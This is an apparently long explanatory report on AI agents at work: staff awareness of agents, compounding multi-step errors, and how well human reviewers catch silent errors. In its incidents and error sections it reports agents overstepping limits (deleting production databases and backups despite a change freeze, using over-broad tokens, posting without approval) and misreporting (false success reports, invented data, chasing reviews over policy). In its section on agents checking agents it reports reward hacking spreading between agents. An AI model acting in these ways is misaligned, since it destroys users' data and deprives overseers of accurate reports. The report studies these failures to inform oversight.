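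People can also be confident that no AI is in use around them when it is. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026) studied Indian workers who find jobs through apps and found that most were unfamiliar with AI. One had heard of it but said the company did not use it. Another, who gave Tesla and automatic driving as an example of AI, felt there was none in the app he worked with. A survey would record the first of these two workers as having heard of AI, and might record that worker's answer about the company as fact.

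None of these surveys checked employees' answers against the software their employers were running. A "no" can therefore mean either that there is no agent or that the employee has not noticed one, and a "yes" may also be wrong.

### Agents that the organisation has missed

Employers can't tell staff about agents they don't know exist. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a computer security non-profit, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January. Of these, 82% said they had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% said this had happened more than once. Token Security, a company that sells tools for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, while the Alliance's analysts interpreted the results.

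The Alliance's headline says that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, which is slightly different from having discovered them, because an agent is no longer unknown once a security team finds it. The survey cannot show how many agents remain undiscovered, and a company that never looks for them will report none.

Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) uses "unknown" to mean an agent or workflow that security or IT had not known about. Somebody else in the company may have known about it, as the retailer's three clerks did. Respondents most often named internal automation and scripting environments as places where they found these agents (51%), followed by platforms for language models (47%). Some finds in the first group may have been ordinary scripts that followed fixed rules.

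In the same survey, 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see the agents in their organisation. So at least half of the sample were highly confident and had also found an agent they had missed. The Alliance treats this as misplaced confidence. That may be right in many cases, but a team that scans its systems every week will find more unknown agents than one that never scans, and will have better reason to be confident.

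For *The State of AI 2026* (2026), Osterman Research surveyed 750 enterprise leaders responsible for data security, information management or AI, and found that 21.1% of organisations could not account for unsanctioned agent activity. The share that could not tell whether employees used unsanctioned AI tools in general rose from 6.3% in 2025 to 17.6%. Part of that increase might come from leaders becoming more honest about what they can't see. AvePoint, which commissioned the study, sells software for governing data and AI, and a finding that companies lack visibility helps it do so. The other 79% only say that they can account for their agents, and the Alliance's survey gives reason to doubt some of them.

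A third vendor's survey is less useful on this point than it first appears. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 90% of 292 executives were confident of their visibility into AI tools, while 52% of 492 knowledge workers had used an AI tool without approval. Okta sells systems that control what people and agents can access. It surveyed the two groups separately, so the confident executives may not have employed the workers who broke the rules. The share of workers who had used unapproved tools also varied by country, from 31% in France to 67% in the United States.

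If an agent is missing from the company's records, the security team can't apply company rules to it. Suppose the retailer requires approval for any refund above £200. The team can apply this rule to the central agent, but not to a feature that a clerk has switched on in the help-desk program without telling anyone. Even if the clerk understands her agent well, she may not know about the rule.

### Knowing which actions were the agent's

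A clerk who knows that an agent handles some refunds still has to work out which refunds it handled. Software development offers the best evidence on this, because programmers save each change to their code as a "commit" with an author and a short message. Commits by coding agents are often labelled, either with a special account as the author or with a line naming the agent as co-author.

These signatures are optional. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that one popular agent lets users replace its signature with any text, and another lets them turn the signature off. The researchers collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 open-source projects, removed the signatures, and trained programs to pick out the agents' work. The programs found some differences. The typical commit message from Claude Code had 73 words, compared with 10 for a human message.

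That was not enough to identify individual commits reliably. In the test data, which came from the period since coding agents became widely available, agents had signed about 6% of the commits. Only 33.2% of the commits that the best detector flagged had an agent's signature. Some of the rest may have been unsigned agent work, so the share of flagged commits that came from agents could be higher. But a manager who relied on the detector to decide whom to question would often accuse people who wrote their own code.

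Horikawa and colleagues describe one such dispute. The maintainer of an open-source media player rejected a contribution of 8,770 new lines as probably written by AI. The contributor replied that they had used AI only for autocompletion, and there was not enough evidence in the surviving records to determine who was right.

Even explicit labels can be wrong. *AgenTag* (2026) found that at least 5% of the proposed code changes attributed to humans in a research dataset included a disclosure that an agent had helped. Some projects deliberately leave such help unrecorded. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) examined the instruction files that projects write for agents. Among projects with rules for commit messages, 7.4% forbid crediting an AI and 3.5% require it. When an agent submits a set of changes for review, about 6% require disclosure of AI use and 2% forbid it.

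Office work usually leaves fewer traces than code. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied the public documentation of 30 widely used agents, including business products that automate office tasks, and found that most do not tell users or third parties by default that they are AI. The researchers did not test the products, and some defaults may have changed since the index's cut-off date of December 2025.

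Employees have their own reasons to keep quiet about using AI. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) reviews earlier research in which people who disclosed their use of AI lost some of their colleagues' trust and appeared less competent. In another study it reviews, workers mentioned AI's contribution only passively, even when clients wanted to be told, because they assumed clients could recognise it.

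People probably can't reliably tell when a teammate is an AI, at least over text. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people worked in groups of three on a short task by text chat. They weren't told that some of their teammates were AI agents. Afterwards, 786 participants judged whether each teammate was a human or an AI, or said they weren't sure. They identified 31.7% of the AI teammates as AI, but also labelled 27.6% of the humans as AI. The difference is small enough that it could be chance.

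Participants who knew more about AI were no better at telling humans from agents. A computer program could do so with high accuracy, so the chats contained useful clues, but people relied on impressions such as speed and fluency. *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) appears to describe the same experiment. The participants were strangers who chatted under pseudonyms for ten minutes. Staff who have worked with a colleague for years would have more to go on, but they might have less when judging a single polite email.

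Even the person who instructs an agent may not know which decisions it made. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) showed a handful of users which choices an AI had made for them while they worked together. Several were surprised at how many there were. One agreed with the final output but realised they had not made the small decisions behind it.

### What staff can catch if they know

The wider team at Outbuild, which makes scheduling software for the construction industry, did not know that an AI agent was working in the company's customer-success operation. Mike Rolfe, its vice-president of product, describes the case in People Managing People's *Do Your Employees Know They're Working Alongside AI Agents?*. The agent monitored accounts, booked calls on behalf of the employees who looked after customers, and drafted reports on which customers might not renew, all without anyone having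 to trigger it. The leadership knew about the agent, but everyone who knew called it an "automation", which is partly why the rest of the team was unaware of it.

One of those employees then joined a call with a customer, who mentioned a scheduled meeting that the employee had never set up. Rolfe says it took weeks to repair trust within the team. Under his new rule, people must know before an agent takes an action in their name that someone else will see. His team has also dropped the word "automation" and now explains that the system will book meetings and notify customers in the employee's name.

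This is one manager's recollection, and it does not show that the agent made a mistake. But if the agent had picked a customer in the middle of a dispute, the employee who knew about it would have had no chance to cancel the meeting.

People Managing People draws a much broader conclusion, that employees are the main layer of error detection for any agent working in their area, but offers no measurements to support it. It argues that managers and compliance staff see totals and reports, while the people doing the work see individual results and know what they should look like. If those people don't know an agent is acting, they won't check its work.

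The claim holds for some errors much better than for others. The following examples from the retailer are hypothetical.

| The agent's error | Who could notice | Would it help them to know that an agent acted? |
|---|---|---|
| It pays twice for the same order | Finance staff, or a simple automatic check | Only in tracing the cause |
| It refuses a valid claim made with a gift card | The customer, and then the clerk who takes the complaint | Yes, because the clerk could look for other refusals like it |
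| It refuses claims for cracked kettles because the database says the batch passed inspection | A warehouse worker who saw the cracked lids | Yes, because the worker would know to pass this on |
| It refuses slightly more claims from some postcodes than from others | An analyst comparing thousands of decisions | Not to anyone who sees one case at a time |

Only the kettle case clearly needs someone close to the work to catch the error. The agent looked up the inspection record and applied the policy correctly, so its log would look fine, and a supervisor reading it would find the same false record. The warehouse worker knows a fact that never entered any system, and nearby staff are hardest to replace when catching an error depends on such a fact. The employee at Outbuild also knew something of this kind, because nobody else could be sure that the employee hadn't booked the meeting and forgotten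 to mention it.

In the other cases, software, customers or analysts can do at least part of the job, though often badly. A customer who receives £60 for a £35 kettle has little reason to complain, and many people who are wrongly refused give up. Nearby staff are therefore one check among several, and they matter more where the others are weak.

Staff can also notice an error without knowing that an agent made it. A clerk who sees a £60 refund for the kettle may correct it, assume that a colleague made a mistake, and so miss the fault that caused it. If she knew that an agent had applied the wrong bundle policy, she might realise that every other bundle was wrong too. Being unaware of agents therefore probably hinders staff more in diagnosing faults than in spotting individual mistakes, though it can prevent both.

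Some staff pass on decisions that they know they did not make. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) studied workers in healthcare, finance and management. The finance workers told customers about loan decisions that automated underwriting systems had made. These workers hear the applicant's side and may learn something the system missed, but they can use that information only if they have someone to report it to and the decision could still change.

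Elestio, another company in the People Managing People article, introduced every agent to its staff as an AI with a documented role, so everyone knew what they were dealing with. But the company had not settled who would review the agents' work. When employees emailed an agent an ambiguous request, it interpreted the request as best it could, and the result sometimes went live without a clear human reviewer.

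### How a study could measure awareness

Evidence on whether staff know of the agents around them is thin because surveys ask staff what they are aware of but don't check what is actually in place. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) reports that 41 of 65 staff in one software organisation said they were not aware of any AI policy. The study did not measure whether a policy existed, so the 41 may have been unaware of a real policy, or there may have been none.

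A better study would compare staff answers with an agent inventory, which is an organisation's record of each agent's purpose, permissions and owner. All the numbers in the rest of this section are invented.

To find the agents, the researchers could scan login records and software purchases, and separately invite staff to report agents in confidence, with a promise that nobody will be punished. They should not rely on the company's own list, because security teams often find agents they had missed. Suppose the scan finds 20 agents, the staff report 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The staff have then reported 60% of the agents in the scan. If they are equally likely to report agents that the scan missed, their 15 reports are 60% of the total, which is therefore about 25. The two lists together contain 23, so about two agents are still missing. The true number would be higher if some agents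 are hard to find by either method, such as one that a single clerk runs through a personal account.

To ask whether an agent is present, the survey should describe tasks in plain words and avoid the term "agent", which many respondents would misunderstand. It might ask, "In the past month, has software decided on refunds in your department and paid them without a person approving each one?" The answers would be "yes", "no" and "don't know". The survey should also ask each person about a similar task that no agent performs, since some people will say yes just because the technology sounds modern.

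Suppose 300 employees are asked whether an agent is involved in two tasks, one that uses an agent and one that doesn't. For the task with an agent, 120 (40%) say yes. For the task without one, 60 (20%) say yes. In an ordinary survey, the 40% would be taken as the share of staff who know about the agent. But if people who don't know say yes 20% of the time, only 25% know. Those 75 people say yes, and so do 45 of the other 225, for a total of 120.

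Each employee would then look at 20 finished pieces of work from their own department, such as refunds or emails, in the program they normally use, and say which ones the agent did. The agent did ten of them and colleagues did the other ten. If employees attribute eight of the agent's ten to the agent, and only one of their colleagues' ten, the program is giving them enough information. If they attribute four of the agent's and three of their colleagues' to the agent, they are doing little better than the participants in Yan and colleagues' experiment. The company could then add a visible label to the agent's work and repeat the test.

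Researchers should record how many errors staff report before asking them any questions, and ask about individual actions last, because staff can infer from a detailed question about an agent that there may be one. Researchers should also collect the answers themselves and give the employer only totals. A clerk who runs an unapproved agent is unlikely to admit it to her manager.

The study could also test People Managing People's claim about error detection by choosing at random which departments learn about their agents immediately and which learn three months later. Researchers would assign whole departments, since colleagues talk to each other, and would need many of them, probably from several companies. They should not delay telling anyone where an agent could do serious harm or where the law requires the employer to inform workers.

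Meanwhile, independent auditors would check the same number of agent decisions in each group. Suppose they find 100 errors in each, of which informed staff had reported 30 and uninformed staff 18. Awareness would then have led to 12 more reports per 100 errors. The researchers should break down the reports by type of error, because all 12 might be cases like the cracked kettles, with no improvement in duplicate payments or small biases between postcodes. They should also count false alarms. If informed staff challenged hundreds of correct refunds, the company would have to weigh the time spent on those against the 12 additional errors reported.

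## How do errors arise and spread when an agent takes many steps?

If the refund agent refunds £60 for a £35 kettle because it read last year's policy on bundles, the mistake came several steps before the payment. Dhanorkar and colleagues list other failures, such as misread requests, errors in using outside tools, lost context and agents' failure to notice their own mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues add misleading reports, and the loss of information when several agents share a job. Most of these would look like normal work in the retailer's records.

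### How a single run goes wrong

A customer whose kettle arrived with a cracked lid asks the shop to put it right. She wants a new lid, but the agent has instructions to settle refund requests, so it takes her message for one, refunds £35 and closes the case. It misread the goal but then found the right order, applied the right policy and paid the right sum, so a supervisor who checks refunds against the policy will not see the mistake.

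An agent can also start with the right goal and move away from it. *Riscurile tăcute ale inteligenței artificiale*, from the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV and drawing on CNBC reporting, describes a customer-service agent that IBM found approving refunds outside the policy. After getting good reviews for such refunds, the agent began to pursue good reviews instead of following the policy. Anyone judging it by its reviews would have thought it was improving.

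Tool calls are another source of error. If the payment tool expects a sum in pence and the agent enters "35", the customer receives 35p instead of £35. The agent might also call a tool that doesn't exist, such as one for ordering spare lids. This is usually less dangerous, because the software returns an error message that the agent can read, whereas a real tool given a wrong input runs anyway. Mitchell and colleagues use "tool hallucination" for both mistakes and for cases where an agent misstates what a tool returned. They cite research by Yin and others in which efforts to improve models' reasoning made the problem worse, so an agent that reasons better may not use tools more reliably.

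An agent can misunderstand a result even when every tool call works. Suppose a customer ordered a kettle 40 days ago and received it 12 days ago. The agent mistakes the order date for the delivery date, concludes that the 30-day limit has passed, refuses the refund and emails the customer citing the rule. The refusal follows logically from the wrong date, so a reviewer who reads "40 days" next to "30-day limit" will agree with it and can find the error only by reopening the order.

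The agent's report can also hide a failure. The payment tool times out, but the agent tells the customer that her money is on its way and marks the case as settled. Nobody at the retailer has a reason to reopen it until she writes again. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, observed a small example when a participant had an agent order a pizza with two side dishes. The participant believed the log. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the basket, but the basket held only two.

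More errors can arise when the retailer divides the job between agents. Say one agent summarises each message and another decides on the refund. A customer mentions that the shop has already sent her a replacement kettle, but the summary contains only "cracked lid, wants money back". The deciding agent doesn't check for earlier remedies and issues the refund. Each agent's log looks sensible by itself, and the missing fact is only in the customer's original message.

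### The arithmetic of 20 steps

Small error rates add up over a long run. If each step is right with probability *p* and steps fail independently, the probability that a run of *n* steps contains no error is *pⁿ*. For example, if each step has a 99% chance of being right, a 20-step run has about an 82% chance of containing no error.

| Chance that each step is right | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
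|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and handles 1,000 requests a day at 20 steps each, about 180 runs a day would contain at least one error.

This calculation is often too pessimistic. Many errors, such as looking up the same order twice, make no difference to the customer. Agents can also correct themselves, for example by reading an error message and trying again. If the agent repairs half of its mistakes before they do harm, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.5% per step, and 90% of 20-step runs succeed instead of 82%.

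The assumption of independence causes a different problem. If an agent got all 20 steps right in 99 runs out of 100 and all 20 wrong in the other one, each step would still be right 99% of the time, but 99% of runs would be free of error. Real agents fall somewhere between this case and full independence, because one false result often spoils later steps. The formula therefore tends to overstate how many runs go wrong, and it doesn't measure how badly they go wrong. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, an article from the hosting company Railway, Abdelwahab observes that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse while trying to fix it.

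The retailer would learn more from checking the outcomes of a few hundred finished runs than from estimating an error rate for each step and multiplying.

### A thousand refunds a day

Suppose the agent processes 1,000 refunds a day and gets 2% of them wrong, or 20. Staff, customers and automatic checks together catch 40% of these errors, or eight, and the other 12 go undetected. If it takes five days to find the underlying fault, 60 undetected errors will have built up.

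A team of 25 clerks handling 40 requests each would let just as many mistakes through if they made them at the same rate and the checks worked equally well. But the clerks' mistakes would vary, with one mistyping a sum, another misreading a date and a third forgetting that gift cards count as payment. The agent's 20 mistakes may all be the same one, such as using the wrong price for every bundle. Mistakes that tend to occur together because they share a cause are called correlated errors.

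Correlated errors are easier to fix. Once the retailer knows that the agent misprices bundles, it can correct the policy file and search for every bundle refund since the fault began, but a search like this won't find the clerks' 60 unrelated mistakes. A single fault can also cause many errors quickly, however. If someone uploads a faulty price list overnight, the agent's error rate could jump from 2% to 30% by morning, while 25 clerks are unlikely to make the same new mistake on the same day unless they all rely on that list. A fault can also harm the same people repeatedly. If the agent refuses gift-card claims, a customer who always pays by gift card will have every claim refused.

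If each of the 20 errors had an independent 40% chance of being caught, the chance that all of them would escape on the first day would be 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000, so someone would almost certainly catch at least one. The underlying fault could still last until day five if each clerk who caught an error corrected that refund and assumed it was a one-off.

Correlated errors can also escape detection together. A check for duplicate payments will miss every mispriced bundle, and few customers report an overpayment. All 20 errors might then go unnoticed each day, adding up to 100 after five days. These would be silent errors, which trigger no alarm, failed check or visible fault.

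Știrile ProTV reports that an AI system at a drinks manufacturer did not recognise the new holiday labels on the company's cans, treated them as a sign of an error and kept ordering more production. The company made hundreds of thousands of extra cans. Noe Ramos of the software company Agiloft, quoted by the broadcaster, calls this general pattern "silent failure at scale".

### Incidents at work

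The best-known failures have been much more obvious. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but this was only an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data.

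Lemkin found the loss himself. His posts, reproduced in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), suggest that he noticed it when he returned to the project between sessions. He had already caught the agent covering up bugs with invented data and false reports. The agent told him that he could not restore the database, but he tried anyway and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, which removes the agent's access to live data instead of relying on it to follow orders.

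A similar failure hit PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, had a coding agent working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent tried to solve this by itself and used an access token with much broader permissions than the token's purpose required. One command then took nine seconds to delete the live data and the backups stored alongside it.

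Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that rental firms quickly lost reservations, and some could not find the records of people arriving to collect their cars. Crane initially said that months of data were gone. Railway, which hosted the database, later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab. Railway keeps separate backups off site, and the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable.

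Abdelwahab identifies a series of causes, each of which might have been harmless alone. The agent found the token in a file on the user's machine. The token had the widest access Railway offers, partly because the process for creating one did not make the narrower options obvious. A person who deleted the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the command the agent used took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that command.

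Crane also asked the agent why it had made the deletion. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked (Business Today, *It took 9 seconds*, 2026). This explanation fits the technical facts but is weak evidence of the cause because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, agents' stated reasoning may not reflect what drove their actions. Replit's agent had similarly explained that it "panicked". The permissions and the missing delay are much firmer evidence, because engineers can inspect them.

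Agents sometimes report their own failures accurately. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault") (Antipov, July 2026) describes an agent running on Claude Opus 5 that mistook a live database for a test one, wiped it and told the developer. Backups restored only part of the data.

It can be hard to decide whether an agent caused an incident. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let its coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters summarised in The Standard. Amazon blames misconfigured permissions and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. Both accounts may be right, since the permissions allowed the deletion and the agent chose to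 make it.

Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon's shopping website had several outages in one week in early 2026, including a six-hour one that blocked checkout for millions of customers. Internal documents originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but Fortune (2026) notes that this reference disappeared before staff met to discuss them. Amazon accepts that AI tools played a part in one incident, in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company calls this a user error, but the tool also produced a false intermediate result, which a person then acted on in the next step.

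In a similar incident at Meta in 2026, an engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The agent posted an incorrect answer publicly without approval. An employee acted on it, and for almost two hours staff could see company and user data they had no permission to view, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). Meta said that nobody mishandled user data. The employee knew the answer came from a bot, so a label was not enough to prevent the mistake.

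The case closest to the refund agent is described in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026). It involves Who Gives A Crap, an Australian company that sells toilet paper by subscription. An email to a customer gave the new price as $69.50 for 24 rolls instead of 48. When the customer queried this, the company's AI agent confirmed the wrong price, and the company suspended the agent. The error came to light because the price had apparently more than doubled and the customer objected. A typo that added 3% to the price would probably have gone unchallenged.

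These incidents are a poor guide to which errors are most common, because obvious errors are more likely to be reported. The owner of an empty database will notice within minutes and may post about it publicly. A company that has been overpaying on bundles since March can't report the error until it discovers it, and may prefer not to report it even then.

### When one agent checks another

A retailer that can't afford to have people check every refund might use a second agent instead. Whether this works depends partly on how agents respond to each other's bad work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this question, with 20,111 agents and with the methods and predictions fixed before each one.

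Each agent received a programming problem and some tests for its code. One test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents from working around the tests and required them to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by writing code that checked for the test's input and returned the wrong answer.

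When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of each other's submissions, and an automatic check labelled submissions as accepted if they passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

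Vaid then replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents that saw one went on to cheat. At the retailer, a checking agent could block a bad refund but leave the method in shared case notes for other agents to copy. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected work from the record would stop this.

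Some other measures did help. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat before the system had accepted the cheat, 20% of agents still cheated, compared with 82% when the warning came after acceptance. Adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Starting a new conversation seems to help more. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation. A new agent with only the first one's notes cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% among agents that had never seen a cheat. A retailer that starts a new run for every refund probably gets some of this protection already.

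The reviewer's success is encouraging, especially as it ran on the same model as the agents it checked. However, it was looking for a violation that the agents' instructions spelled out. The experiments did not test whether a reviewer notices an honest mistake that it would have made itself. Such correlated errors can let many more mistakes through. Suppose the retailer's checking agent misses one error in ten. If its misses are unrelated to the refund agent's mistakes, two of the 20 daily errors get through. But if half of the 20 come from an outdated policy page that both agents read, the checker approves those ten and misses one of the others, so 11 get through. Giving the checker a different model might not help if it reads the same page.

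The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the models' ranking may depend on the task. About 80% of the agents in Vaid's experiments ran on a single OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The experiments are strong evidence that cheating can spread between agents, but they don't show how often it spreads in customer service.

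### Compared with people

These errors alone don't show that the retailer should go back to clerks, because people also misread requests, type wrong sums, trust outdated wikis and forget to pass on what a customer told them. Meta's spokesperson pointed out that a human could have posted the same bad advice. The Verge replied that a human might have tested it first, which is plausible but hard to prove for a single case. To settle the question for refunds, the retailer would have to give clerks and the agent the same requests and compare their error rates. It would also have to compare the damage their errors do, because an agent that makes half as many mistakes could still be worse if one of them deletes the order database.

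Agents also tend to leave fuller records than people do. A clerk may not remember why they refused a refund in March, but an agent's log can show which order it opened, which policy it read and what sum it entered. An analyst who learns about the bundle error can therefore find the affected customers in an afternoon. In the PocketOS case, Railway could identify the command that deleted the data.

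The value of these records depends on who or what wrote them. If ordinary software records that a £60 payment went through, that is good evidence that it did. An agent's own description of its work is less reliable, as the missing pizza side dish shows. Logs are also long and repetitive, and participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study found them tiring to review. If the policy page was out of date when the agent read it, the log will help only if the retailer also kept that version of the page.

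## Can the people supervising agents catch their mistakes?

The log of a refund run helps only if someone reads it and recognises what is wrong. In three experiments published in 2026, people supervising AI agents let through 46% to 86% of the errors that no alarm or failed check revealed. In the two experiments that recorded their confidence, they were often confident about work that was wrong. Most of the evidence comes from programming, and researchers disagree about whether people supervise better or worse as they gain experience.

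### An older problem with automation

This difficulty is much older than language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating industrial plants could add to the problems with human operators instead of removing them. Machines ran the process, while the operator had to watch a system that nearly always worked and take over when it didn't.

People need practice to take over from an automated system, but automation deprives them of it. Bainbridge cited studies of operators changing a plant's output level. Experienced operators changed it smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators made it swing back and forth around the target. Skills like these fade without use. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from watching a system to controlling it. Automation also tends to take over the easy parts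 of a job, which can make the remaining parts harder.

The same could happen at the retailer. Before it had an agent, a clerk settled forty refunds a day, most of them simple, and learned what ordinary orders and prices look like. Now the agent settles the simple ones and she gets the disputes. She sees fewer ordinary cases, so she is less likely to notice a wrong price.

Later research on automation distinguishes several ways supervision fails. Complacency means watching a reliable system less closely, as when a supervisor never opens the kettle order. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, as when a supervisor opens the order, sees that the £60 also paid for a toaster, and still approves a £60 refund. Mitchell and colleagues also describe anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see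 it before forming their own. More time for checking might prevent complacency but do little about automation bias or anchoring.

### An experiment with planted errors

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested supervision of an agent directly in *Looks Fine to Me*. They asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent, which wrote a function from a written brief. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a silent error that the automatic checks missed in two others, and failed the checks in the remaining two, where a comment explained the problem.

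Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent. Their code had to pass the checks before they could hand it in, but the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality. Each of the two rounds had three tasks, one of each kind. Between rounds, participants saw how well their first three solutions had done.

People readily identified the visible failures, but they found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent errors (39%). After each task, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement. For 34 of the 43 silent errors that remained (79%), they gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was barely higher when people had fixed the error, averaging 4.30 in the first round, compared with 4.12 when they had not. A manager will therefore learn little about whether reviewers fixed the errors by asking how sure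 they are.

Asking people how thoroughly they checked is a little more informative. The sixteen people who fixed one silent error and missed the other rated their checking almost a point higher, on average, for the one they fixed. These ratings are useful only for comparing one person's reviews with each other, because people who generally rated themselves high did not check more than people who rated themselves low.

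Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the error. When they caught it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), probably because they were reading or thinking. Software that monitors reviewers' keyboards could easily count this time as idle. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably showed who was about to miss an error.

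### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened to each of the 71 silent errors.

| What the participant did | Silent errors |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error without recognising it | 5 |
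| Recognised the error but did not fix it | 4 |
| Found the error with a relevant test and fixed it | 26 |
| Fixed the error in another way, such as by reading the code | 2 |

One task required code that added up a member's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero and the code would give a different number. Participants fixed this error 75% of the time, compared with only 8% in the hardest task.

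Few of the misses happened because people did nothing. In more than half, people made extra checks but never worked out what specifically might be wrong. Some asked the agent to check its own code, which left the agent to decide what to look for. Automation bias in the strict sense could explain at most the five misses in which people had the evidence in front of them. Extra time would therefore help most reviewers only if they also knew what to test.

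Programming skill seems to help people fix silent errors. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated long tasks to AI agents were not measurably more thorough or successful than people who rarely did.

Feedback may also help. Participants fixed 28% of silent errors in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their first-round results. They made extra checks about as often as before, but they targeted the checks better and understood the results better. Practice or suspicion may explain some of the improvement. After seeing the first results, one participant concluded that the questions might contain a trap, which someone reviewing refunds would rarely suspect.

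A visible failure might also make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the two groups did not face the same mix of tasks. Overall, people fixed roughly 40% of silent errors whether or not they had seen a visible failure earlier in that round. If the effect is real, the alertness that follows an incident at the retailer might fade after a few correct refunds.

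The 39% is a poor estimate of what supervisors catch at work. The participants were aged 19 to 35, most rated their Python skills as intermediate, and the code was for an experiment. One said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort. All of this may have lowered their success. But two-thirds of the tasks contained an error, which gave participants much more reason to be suspicious than a supervisor who sees one wrong refund in fifty. The finding on confidence is more likely to apply at work, because it held in both rounds, even after people had learned what they had missed.

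### How developers check agents in their jobs

The experiment could not show what people do when they are responsible for the code. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 combined advance controls, joint planning, monitoring, and review in their jobs.

The developers rarely monitored agents in real time. Most never deliberately read an agent's reasoning as it worked, and the few who looked mostly skimmed. The researchers suspect this was because developers had split their projects into small tasks that the agent finished quickly. Some developers treated an unusually long run as a sign of trouble. One found that redirecting an agent seldom worked, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

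They put more effort into reviewing finished code, but found it hard to understand code they had not written. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Every correction also created more to review, because an agent asked to fix one thing might change several others.

To cope, developers took shortcuts. Many treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, so they reviewed the plan and largely ignored the intermediate steps. At the retailer, reviewing only the plan would miss the mispriced bundles. Many also treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct, although every silent error in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment had passed its tests. One developer said nobody would need to read the code if the tests were good enough, but people would then have to take full responsibility for the tests.

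Developers also skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything that looked wrong, and they trusted the agent more in areas they did not know. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code looked legitimate, but admitted they could not judge Go code well. Another gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

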